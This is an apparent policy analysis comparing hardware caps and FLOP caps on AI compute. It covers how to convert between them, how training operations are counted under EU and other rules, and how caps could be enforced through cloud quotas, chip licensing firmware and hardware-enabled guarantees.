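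No company ever had to comply with the caps. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and set 15 May as the main compliance date. On 13 May, under President Trump, it announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. But the rule formally stayed in force, which left companies to judge the legal risk, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In June the code still listed the cap of 790 million TPP.

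The November 2026 rule finally removed most of the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule's hardware caps, the most detailed any government has written, therefore provide useful definitions but no evidence on whether officials could have kept the totals accurate. Besides its controls on rented access, the November rule requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies, because BIS fears that buyers in those countries will pass the chips on.

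### Counting speed or counting chips

A cap on the number of chips would be simpler than a cap on their combined FLOP/s, but it would allow more computing power as chips get faster. Sixteen A100s have a combined speed of 4,992 TFLOP/s, 16 H100s reach 15,824, and 16 of Nvidia's later B200s reach about 36,000. An actor allowed 16 chips could therefore increase its computing power about sevenfold by replacing A100s with B200s.

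The gap between the number of chips and their computing power can grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. The average chip shipped was therefore about 20% faster than in the previous quarter.

A cap in FLOP/s has the opposite effect, since each new generation of chips reduces the number an actor may own. Barnett's cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s allows 16 A100s, 5 H100s or 2 B200s. Once a new chip exceeds that limit by itself, an actor under the cap couldn't own one and would have to look for older models that manufacturers no longer make. A strict cap may therefore need an exception that lets each actor own one chip, or a supply of slower chips.

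A government can also let the cap rise. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for approved companies grew eightfold in two years, on a schedule that BIS set in advance from its forecast of the largest clusters. BIS's later *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits total shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau to 50% of the volume shipped to American customers for use in the United States. This limit adjusts without a forecast, but it lets China buy more chips as American purchases grow.

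## How the two caps convert, and where they come apart

A hardware cap limits speed and a FLOP cap limits an amount, so anyone who knows how long the chips run, and how close to their peak, can convert one into the other. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give a formula for estimating a model's training compute, and it works equally well for caps:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the number of operations performed, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip, U the utilisation and L the running time in seconds. For a mix of different chips, their combined peak speed replaces N × H. A hardware cap limits this combined speed.

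A hardware cap always limits how many operations an actor can run in a month, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a month has a fixed number of seconds. But an actor under a FLOP cap can have any amount of hardware. With a thousand times as many chips, it can stay within the same budget by running them for a thousandth of the time.

The conversions below are calculated from this formula, not taken from published figures. Unless stated otherwise, they assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and chips that run day and night. Barnett's example of a 5,000 TFLOP/s cap therefore allows 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 operations in 30 days, or about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is about five times his example of a FLOP cap, 10^21 FLOP a month, though he never presented the two as equivalents. One H100 would take the whole month to reach the FLOP cap, while 1,000 H100s would reach it in 42 minutes.

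### Bursts under a FLOP cap

Running one H100 for a month takes about 700 chip-hours, and so does running 1,000 H100s for 42 minutes. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed a bulk price of $2 per chip-hour. At that price either option costs about $1,400, so a researcher who can rent at that rate has little reason to wait a month for the result.

Suppose the researcher divides the budget into 30 equal experiments, each depending on the previous result. A single H100 produces about one result a day, while 1,000 H100s produce one every 84 seconds. The FLOP cap still limits how many experiments of that size the researcher can run in a month, but not how quickly the results arrive. A burst also suits work that needs many chips but few operations, such as testing ways to spread a model across a large cluster.

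In practice, 100,000 H100s would take longer than the theoretical 25 seconds to use up the monthly budget. Training consists of thousands of successive updates, and the chips have to exchange results at each one, so spreading a small model over that many chips would leave most of them waiting. Buying 1,000 H100s for one short burst a month would also waste tens of millions of dollars of hardware, unless the buyer could use them for something the cap didn't count, such as serving customers.

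If an actor does have the chips, though, only the FLOP cap prevents a much larger run. With 1,000 H100s, an actor that stopped obeying its FLOP cap would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. To match that, an actor with the five H100s that Barnett's hardware cap allows would first have to get more chips.

A shorter budget period reduces the difference. A daily budget of 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP gives almost the same monthly total as the 5,000 TFLOP/s cap, and 1,000 H100s would use it up in about seven minutes. A per-second FLOP budget would in effect limit how much hardware an actor could run at once, but not how many idle chips it could own.

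### Patience under a hardware cap

Five H100s would need about 16 years to perform 10^24 FLOP and 160 years to perform 10^25. A hardware cap alone doesn't forbid either training run, because it doesn't limit total FLOP.

A FLOP cap that renewed automatically would have the same weakness, because a developer could spread one run over several budget periods. But a regulator can refuse to renew a FLOP budget, whereas a hardware cap has no renewal at which to intervene. One of Barnett's suggestions is to reset the budget only after an audit.

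Hardware caps can still work by making a forbidden run too slow to be worth attempting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, require approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and ban those above 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. They describe an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware as "infeasibly slow". MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* is more cautious, and says only that a 730-day run would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected.

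Limited memory also makes it harder to compensate for having few chips by training for longer. Five H100s have 400 gigabytes of memory in total, and common training methods need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with more than about 25 billion parameters wouldn't fit without slower workarounds. A developer could train a smaller model on more data, but that usually uses the same number of operations less efficiently.

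### The longest sensible training run

The main reason not to train a model for years is that a run started later can overtake a long one. Suppose two developers have the same chips and the same deadline two years away, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. One developer starts at once and trains for two years with today's methods. The other waits a year, then trains for one year with the better methods. The later run performs half as many operations, but uses them three times as efficiently, so it ends with 50% more effective compute.

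Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this trade-off into a simple model. A developer with a fixed sum of money buys chips at time S and trains until a deadline T. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, so the total compute at the deadline is proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

The first factor rises as the developer waits, and the second falls. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

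T − S = 1/g

With g at 0.281 a year, their estimate for hardware alone, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Better methods add 0.541 to g, which cuts the best length to 1.2 years. If the developer's spending is also growing, the best length falls to 6.5 months, or to 10.2 months if the developer can add new chips during the run.

Epoch AI later updated the inputs to yearly gains of 3-fold from methods and 1.35-fold in computing power per dollar. The formula then gives 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have been shorter, at two to four months according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). But Epoch AI found that their length had been growing about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, on that trend, would reach the limit around May 2027.

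The model assumes that developers want the most compute by a deadline, but that is only part of how they decide. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run* challenges the model with data. According to a reply to that post, a limit of about a year should still roughly hold, but developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. A secret project would lose less by waiting, since it would have no market share.

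Under a hardware cap, however, an actor already at its FLOP/s limit gains no speed by waiting for better chips, because the cap allows it fewer of them. Waiting is worthwhile only if training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, the longest sensible run is 1/ln 3 years, or about 11 months, in which five H100s perform about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If they improve tenfold a year, which Anson Ho thinks most likely, the longest sensible run is about five months. Both are far shorter than the 16 years those five H100s would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a run of that length makes no sense.

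However, the longest sensible run depends on how fast training methods improve, and a cap may be meant to slow that progress. If methods improved by only 20% a year, the limit would be about five and a half years, and if they stopped improving, a run could last until the chips wore out. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better methods. If that held the gains below about 65% a year, a two-year run on 16 H100s would make sense under this model. A government that combines a hardware cap with limits on research therefore can't rely on developers to keep their runs short, and also needs a threshold for the total operations used to train one AI model.

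### Utilisation and number format

Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical utilisation for training language models, and the 40% used so far is the midpoint of that range. A 5,000 TFLOP/s cap could therefore allow anything from 2.6 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days. The only firm upper limit is 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which assumes 100% utilisation.

A developer that raises its utilisation from 40% to 60% can get 50% more operations from the same chips in the same time. It can use the extra operations for training under a hardware cap, but under a FLOP cap its total is fixed, so it only finishes sooner and saves money. Hardware caps therefore give engineers a much stronger reason to keep chips busy.

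The number format matters as much. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so five H100s training in 8-bit would perform about 10^22 FLOP a month and reach 10^24 in eight years instead of 16. The format also explains most of the difference between Scher and colleagues' estimate of two years for 16 H100s and the five years the same chips would take in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

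Lower precision needn't loosen a FLOP cap. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation still counts as one. Under either rule, a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit uses up its FLOP budget twice as fast. If it had time to spare, it would do better to stay with 16-bit, whereas a developer under a hardware cap would want the least precise format that still trained a good model.

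That format is still getting coarser. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in a 4-bit format closely matched a version trained in 8-bit. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit with 16-bit training on models of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens, the 4-bit models' error was less than 1.2% and 0.81% higher, respectively, but only because the last 15% of the layers stayed in 16-bit. With every layer of the smaller model in 4-bit, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

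The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do. If 4-bit arithmetic runs at four times the 16-bit speed and 15% of the work stays in 16-bit, training goes about 2.8 times as fast. A hardware cap defined by 16-bit speed would then allow nearly three times as many operations as its drafters calculated. Disputes over which operations to count also make any conversion less certain.

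The table converts five hardware caps into FLOP caps, assuming 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic. The FLOP figures would be half as large at 20% utilisation and twice as large for 8-bit training on H100s. The two caps in each row match only if the chips run continuously. With enough chips, an actor limited only by the monthly FLOP cap could use its whole allowance in an afternoon.

| Hardware cap, TFLOP/s | H100s | FLOP in a day | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year |
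|---|---|---|---|---|
| 989 | 1 | 3.4 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^22 |
| 15,824 | 16 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| 79,120 | 80 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 8.2 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 989,000 | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

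## Counting the operations an actor has used

To enforce a FLOP cap, someone has to add up the operations an actor has performed. Developers usually estimate this total either from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

To process one token, a language model multiplies a number by each of its parameters and adds the results together, which takes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it produces the model's prediction of the next token. In training, a backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations again. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues therefore multiply the forward pass by three, for a total of six operations per parameter per token:

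C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counted each time they are used. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. In another, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens, while a model six times that size took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP with 3.3 trillion tokens. Running a trained model to answer users needs no backward pass, so the 6 becomes a 2.

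The formula works for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the model. For these, P should include only the parameters that are active for one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 6 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

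The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. The Commission considers this negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens it processes at once. Every large language model meets that condition, so the condition appears to be a mistake. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites instead compares the number of tokens with the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. At a width of 4,096, attention doubles the work once the model processes about 49,000 tokens at a time. The short formula can therefore badly undercount the operations used in training on long documents.

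### Counting from the hardware

The second method uses the same formula that converts a hardware cap into a FLOP cap: chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. The first two factors give chip-hours, which cloud companies already record for billing (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). However, each company's records cover only its own machines, and there may be no outside records of chips that a developer runs in its own buildings.

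Utilisation is harder to establish. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs, and estimates it from similar models when a developer doesn't report it. The same number of chip-hours could therefore yield 3 × 10^24 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has enough information, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

The peak speed and the utilisation also have to refer to the same number format. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic and reported 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s for pre-training. At the 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation, that comes to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, reasonably close to the count from the model. An auditor who used the 8-bit peak and left utilisation at 40% would get 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too high because the chips reached only about 17% of their 8-bit peak.

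### One model, counted both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and its main training used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta also reported 30.84 million H100-hours and a utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the hardware method gives:

(3.084 × 10^7 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

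The hardware count is 16% higher, probably in part because the hours include interruptions. Meta said that useful training took up a little over 90% of the time, and reducing the hardware count by a tenth gives about 4.0 × 10^25 operations. Including attention raises the count from the model by about 4%, also to about 4.0 × 10^25. The two counts agree this closely partly by luck, since assuming 43% utilisation would have raised the hardware count by more than 7%.

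Sometimes the methods disagree much more. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for an unnamed "Model H" with one billion parameters, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The description matches Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. Counting from parameters and tokens gives 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about a tenth as much. If the hours cover just that training, the chips ran at about 5% of their peak. Perhaps training so small a model used the chips inefficiently, or perhaps the hours include other work. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and the choice of method determines whether this model reaches that threshold.

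The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is too wide for a FLOP cap, because a developer that reported using exactly its limit of 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.3 × 10^24.

Hardware records are the better starting point for a cap because they cover everything the chips did. Counting from models would require the parameters and tokens for each of perhaps thousands of experiments, and a developer could leave some out. But an auditor could use this method to count the operations in the largest runs, and ask for an explanation when the two totals differ by more than, say, 20%.

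### What goes into the total

The European Commission generally expects a provider checking whether its model exceeds the 10^25 threshold to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. If the provider generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it should count the operations for all 100. But the Commission also allows a long list of exclusions, most of which Casper and colleagues would count.

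| Operations spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's own parameters | Count | Count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Count | Count |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Count | Count, unless another developer released it free |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless another developer released it free |
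| Training reward models | Leave out | Count |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | Leave out if only people learned from them | Count abandoned versions; basic research is a grey area |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Testing the model | Leave out | Count, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |

The European Commission's annex says providers need not include the compute used to train a teacher model when they count its student's compute. Running the teacher to produce private training data does count. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge gave a common but incorrect account of the rules when it described the EU as adding the teacher's compute to the student's.

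The total for Llama 3.2 1B depends heavily on which rules are used. Meta made it by cutting down an 8-billion-parameter model, then trained it to imitate the outputs of that model and a 70-billion-parameter one. This training took about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, counted from the model. Adding the training of the 8-billion-parameter model, whose parameters Meta reused, brings the total to about 7.9 × 10^23, and adding that of the 70-billion-parameter model brings it to about 7.1 × 10^24. The Commission's rules give roughly the second figure, and those of Casper and colleagues give roughly the third. Casper and colleagues' exemption for open models wouldn't apply, because Meta itself had released the two larger models only about two months earlier.

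Repeated calculations make a smaller difference. During training, a developer can save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. Doing this throughout adds one more forward pass, so the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. Casper and colleagues would also count multiplications by zero, because the chips still perform them.

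They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only complete training runs and leave out recalculation and discarded versions. They give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of a misleadingly narrow count. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for the model, but that figure left out the development of R1, the more powerful model that served as V3's teacher.

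Casper and colleagues would allow estimates, which they compare to the "fair value" that accountants give an asset with no market price. They would require an itemised report with a reason for every estimate and exemption. They also want a separate limit on cost, because a developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid, even if it can't count the operations. Under a FLOP cap, an auditor could use those payments to look for unreported operations.

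The Commission's list would be a poor basis for a FLOP cap because it leaves out most research. Casper and colleagues' approach fits better, as long as each operation counts only in the budget period when it ran.

### Operations or chip-hours

California's SB 27 would limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to AI research. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that supports the bill and has advised one of its sponsors, but they call this measure gameable and unfair. A developer can choose the method, and assign its chips to research or serving, in whatever way makes its research share look smallest. A company with a wider mix of chips has more ways to do this.

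To see how large the effect could be, suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for research and 10,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s for serving customers, all 24 hours a day. A B200's peak speed without sparsity is about 2,250 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 9,000 in 4-bit. The last row assumes 40% utilisation for research and 10% for serving, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when serving.

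| What each chip-hour counts for | H100 on research | B200 on serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 16-bit peak speed, TFLOP/s | 989 | 2,250 | 30.5% |
| 16-bit peak for research, 4-bit peak for serving | 989 | 9,000 | 9.9% |
| Estimated actual 16-bit speed | 396 | 225 | 64% |

The developer's research share ranges from about 10% to 64% depending on how it is measured, even though its activities are the same. The 50% figure overstates how much of the hardware's power goes to research, because the H100s are slower. The 30.5% figure seems fairest as a measure of hardware. The 9.9% figure is misleading because it rates each B200 at a speed the chip can reach only with much coarser arithmetic, but doesn't rate the H100s that way.

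This could severely weaken a share cap. Under a 20% limit, a developer that owns only B200s could put half its chips on research and still report 20%, if it counted research at the 16-bit peak and serving at the 4-bit peak. A competitor with only H100s, which have no 4-bit floating-point mode, could count serving at the 8-bit peak, put a third of its chips on research, and also report 20%. It is uncertain whether regulators would accept such a method, but a bill that lets developers choose how to count operations encourages them to try it.

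One remedy is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each, as American export rules do. A B200 then scores 36,000 in either format (2,250 × 16 or 9,000 × 4), and the research share in the example is 30.5% whichever format the developer uses for serving. This is a good rule for comparing uses of compute, but it would loosen a FLOP cap, because an 8-bit operation would use half as much of the budget as a 16-bit one. A FLOP cap should therefore count every operation equally, as the Commission and Epoch AI do.

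*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's alternative. Each company would log every job's chip type, time and chip-hours (the paper calls them "GPU-hours"), then convert the total to H100-equivalents. About every two weeks, it would publish how it divided its compute, along with the conversion ratios, and an outside auditor would check the figures. Idle chips, which a count of operations would miss, would get their own category.

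The conversion still requires a judgement about how to compare chips. One B200 equals about 2.3 H100s by 16-bit speed and 2.4 by memory bandwidth, but 4.5 if each chip is rated at its fastest format. In the example, these ratios would make the research share 30%, 29% and 18% respectively. Publishing the ratios would at least let outsiders redo the calculation, and using the same ratio for a chip regardless of its task would prevent the worst manipulation. A regulator could go further and set the ratios itself, so that companies couldn't choose ratios that favoured their own chips.

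Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure because they ignore utilisation. Dean and Larsen's scheme would treat two research teams with equal chip-hours the same even if one performed three times as many operations. That may be tolerable for dividing up a company's compute, but a FLOP cap is supposed to limit the operations themselves.

A compromise for FLOP caps would be to charge every chip-hour at a fixed utilisation. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, each H100-hour would use up 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP of the budget, and a budget of 10^24 would allow about 700,000 H100-hours. Auditors could check this from bills and logs without disputing the operation count of every run. Developers would get more operations than the cap allows if their actual utilisation was above 40%, and fewer if it was below. The regulator would also have to raise the charge for training in 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, or developers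 using those formats could do several times as much work as the regulator intended.

### What outsiders know in 2026

For now, only the companies and a few regulators could run such a check. Ansari finds that EU, American and British policies have all relied on companies' own figures, and that none includes an independent technical way to confirm them.

According to Our World in Data, about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no training compute figure. The gaps are worst among the newest leading models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that developers have published no figure for any model on her timeline of leading systems, and that outsiders have rough estimates for almost none of those from the past year. An exception is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which has the highest estimate in the database at about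 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI sorts its estimates by how far off they might be. A "confident" estimate should be within a factor of three of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of ten and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31, each with 90% probability. Even if the GPT-6 Astra estimate were 31 times too high, the model's training would have used about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the EU's threshold. Rough estimates can therefore sometimes show whether a model exceeds a threshold, but they can't show whether a developer has gone 20% over its budget.

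Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that the companies could publish better figures at once because they already have them. The public could then judge how much of AI's progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's version of the argument, replied that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that operations on different chips aren't equivalent. His objection is reasonable, given how much the figures for Llama 3.2 1B differ. Companies could largely address it by publishing the numbers of parameters and tokens, the chip-hours and the chip types alongside the total. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* points out that even the chip types are often missing now.

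A FLOP cap would need totals for whole companies, which are even harder to find. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's hardware from the company's yearly electricity capacity, assuming that each year's new chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling, with some delay for delivery. This shows roughly how much computing OpenAI could do, but not how busy the chips were or how much of their work a cap would count.

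## Enforcing a FLOP cap and renewing the budget

To enforce a FLOP cap, a regulator needs a count that the capped actor can't easily change, and a way to stop the actor when its budget runs out. Barnett suggests that a regulator could do both by allocating each actor's operations through centralised cloud computing, or by having the chips count their own operations and stop at a limit. Researchers who study international AI agreements have worked out a third approach, in which companies run their own data centres and inspectors check their accounts.

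### Quotas from cloud providers

Cloud companies already meter developers' use of rented chips for billing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider these records very hard or impossible for customers to alter. They define a customer's "compute budget" as the most operations the customer could perform during a rental.

To turn this record into a limit, the regulator would allot each actor a quota of operations. The provider would convert the quota into chip-hours and deduct each job from the balance. Checking the monthly bill would be too late, because a customer with 1,000 H100s could use up the monthly 10^21 FLOP in Barnett's example in under an hour. The provider would instead have to reserve the chip-hours before a job starts and end the job when they run out.

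Stopping a customer is the easy part of enforcing a FLOP cap. Providers routinely suspend accounts, and they could also turn off a single job or reduce the number of chips a customer can use.

If the cap exempts serving, the provider also has to distinguish serving from training without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues think this is feasible for very large jobs, because training keeps many chips steadily busy and has them exchange data in recognisable patterns. In one set of experiments, software recognised AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. But the researchers mostly ran those jobs themselves and had no reason to disguise them, whereas a developer would get a larger budget by passing off training as serving. Even without disguise, a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer.

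If five providers each gave a customer its full quota without knowing about the others, the customer would have five times its cap. Banks face a similar problem when criminals split one large payment into several small ones to avoid automatic reporting. A central account would keep the customer within its cap if every company renting out chips had to deduct a job's operations from the account before starting the job. Ansari points out that customers can also move to providers in countries with weaker rules, which the account would not cover.

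Cloud quotas are harder to enforce on the largest developers because many of them own data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal use like a customer's, but the company would then be measuring its own use. Quotas therefore work better for start-ups and universities than for Google or Meta, unless the law requires everyone under the cap to use somebody else's chips.

This is still the most mature of the three approaches. Ansari, who assessed 20 ways of governing AI hardware in April 2026, rates billing records and the power to cut off customers as deployable now. Identity checks that work across providers would need more engineering but no new research.

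### Licences that run out

A chip can also do its own metering, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Onni Aarne, Gabriel Kulp and their colleagues proposed offline licensing, in which an AI chip works only while it holds a valid licence and can check the licence without an internet connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed plan that needs only new firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

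Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a secret key, and the chip uses a matching public key to check the signature. The process has four steps:

1. When the chip starts, it looks for a stored licence. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before.
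2. If the chip finds no valid licence, it shows an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowed cycles to its balance.
4. It deducts cycles as it runs. When the balance reaches zero, it halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last a little over six days. In that time, the chip could perform at most about 5.5 × 10^20 16-bit operations.

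Counting cycles works well for switching chips on and off, which was the design's aim. It works less well for a FLOP cap because, like counting chip-hours, it ignores utilisation.

Each licence limits only one chip, so the regulator would also have to track the total FLOP it has licensed to each actor. If a developer has 1,000 chips and a budget of 10^21 FLOP, its licences must not allow more than 10^21 FLOP in total. Buying more chips would not increase this budget, and licences for rented chips could count towards the same total. This would cover both developers that own data centres and customers that use several providers, as long as all their chips require licences.

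In Petrie's design, a chip loses whatever is left of its licence when it powers off, so a crash soon after loading the example licence would waste nearly a week's allowance. Smaller licences would waste less, but the chip would need more of them, and it records used licences in write-once memory that may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. With 100 bits and one bit per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years.

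According to Ansari, Kulp and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe a gentler version in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. This would help an honest owner whose renewal is late, but it would allow far too much computing under a strict cap. A thousand expired H100s would still match ten licensed ones, performing about 10^22 FLOP a month, which is ten times Barnett's example budget.

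The firmware version is also vulnerable to physical tampering. Petrie expects such attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This gives some protection against a large developer, but much less against a small laboratory that only has to unlock five chips.

### Building the limit into the hardware

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more secure version that puts thousands of small "security blocks" on each chip. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or directing data, and keeps its own allowance. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

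A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and then raises its allowance by a set amount. It deducts one for every operation it performs and stops working when the allowance reaches zero.

Counting a block's operations is closer to counting FLOP than counting clock cycles is, but an "operation" is whatever the block does. If the block directs packets of data, the count is a number of packets. A regulator would have to work out how many FLOP a given number of packets allows, which would depend on the type of chip and the job.

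Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could apply more complicated rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

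An ordinary offline licence treats training and serving alike, but a guarantee processor could in principle tell them apart and count only training. Guarantee processors could also combine their records across thousands of chips to prove that a model's training stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact total. A regulator could change the counting rules through firmware updates. Owners might have to install these every three months, for example, or the processor would block the chip.

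All this depends on hardware that nobody has built. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support less sophisticated rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari adds that the guarantee processor would be a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much it would slow down the AI chip.

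### What today's chips can already do

The H100 already has several of the parts a licensing system would need. The table shows what existed in April 2026, based on Ansari's assessment and Petrie's reading of Nvidia's documents.

| Part | Use in a FLOP cap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Counters for FLOP, memory traffic and power | Measuring use | In the H100, but built for debugging and accessible through firmware |
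| Checks that firmware is genuine and not outdated | Preventing owners from removing the limit | In the H100 |
| Signed reports about the chip's state | Showing that the limit is active and how much the chip has used | In the H100, but may need extra fields |
| A licence check that halts the chip | Stopping an overrun | Designed |
| Security blocks across the chip | Resisting physical attacks | Designed |
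| Guarantee processor and tamper-proof enclosure | Applying detailed rules | Designed |

Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest option to start with, but the weakest protection against a determined cheater. They might be enough for national rules that companies are willing to follow, but a treaty between rivals would need something like flexHEGs.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware for on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have it sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie thought a firmware version could be ready within a year and could also run on chips already sold. Governments would still have to get owners to install it, perhaps by making it a condition for buying more chips.

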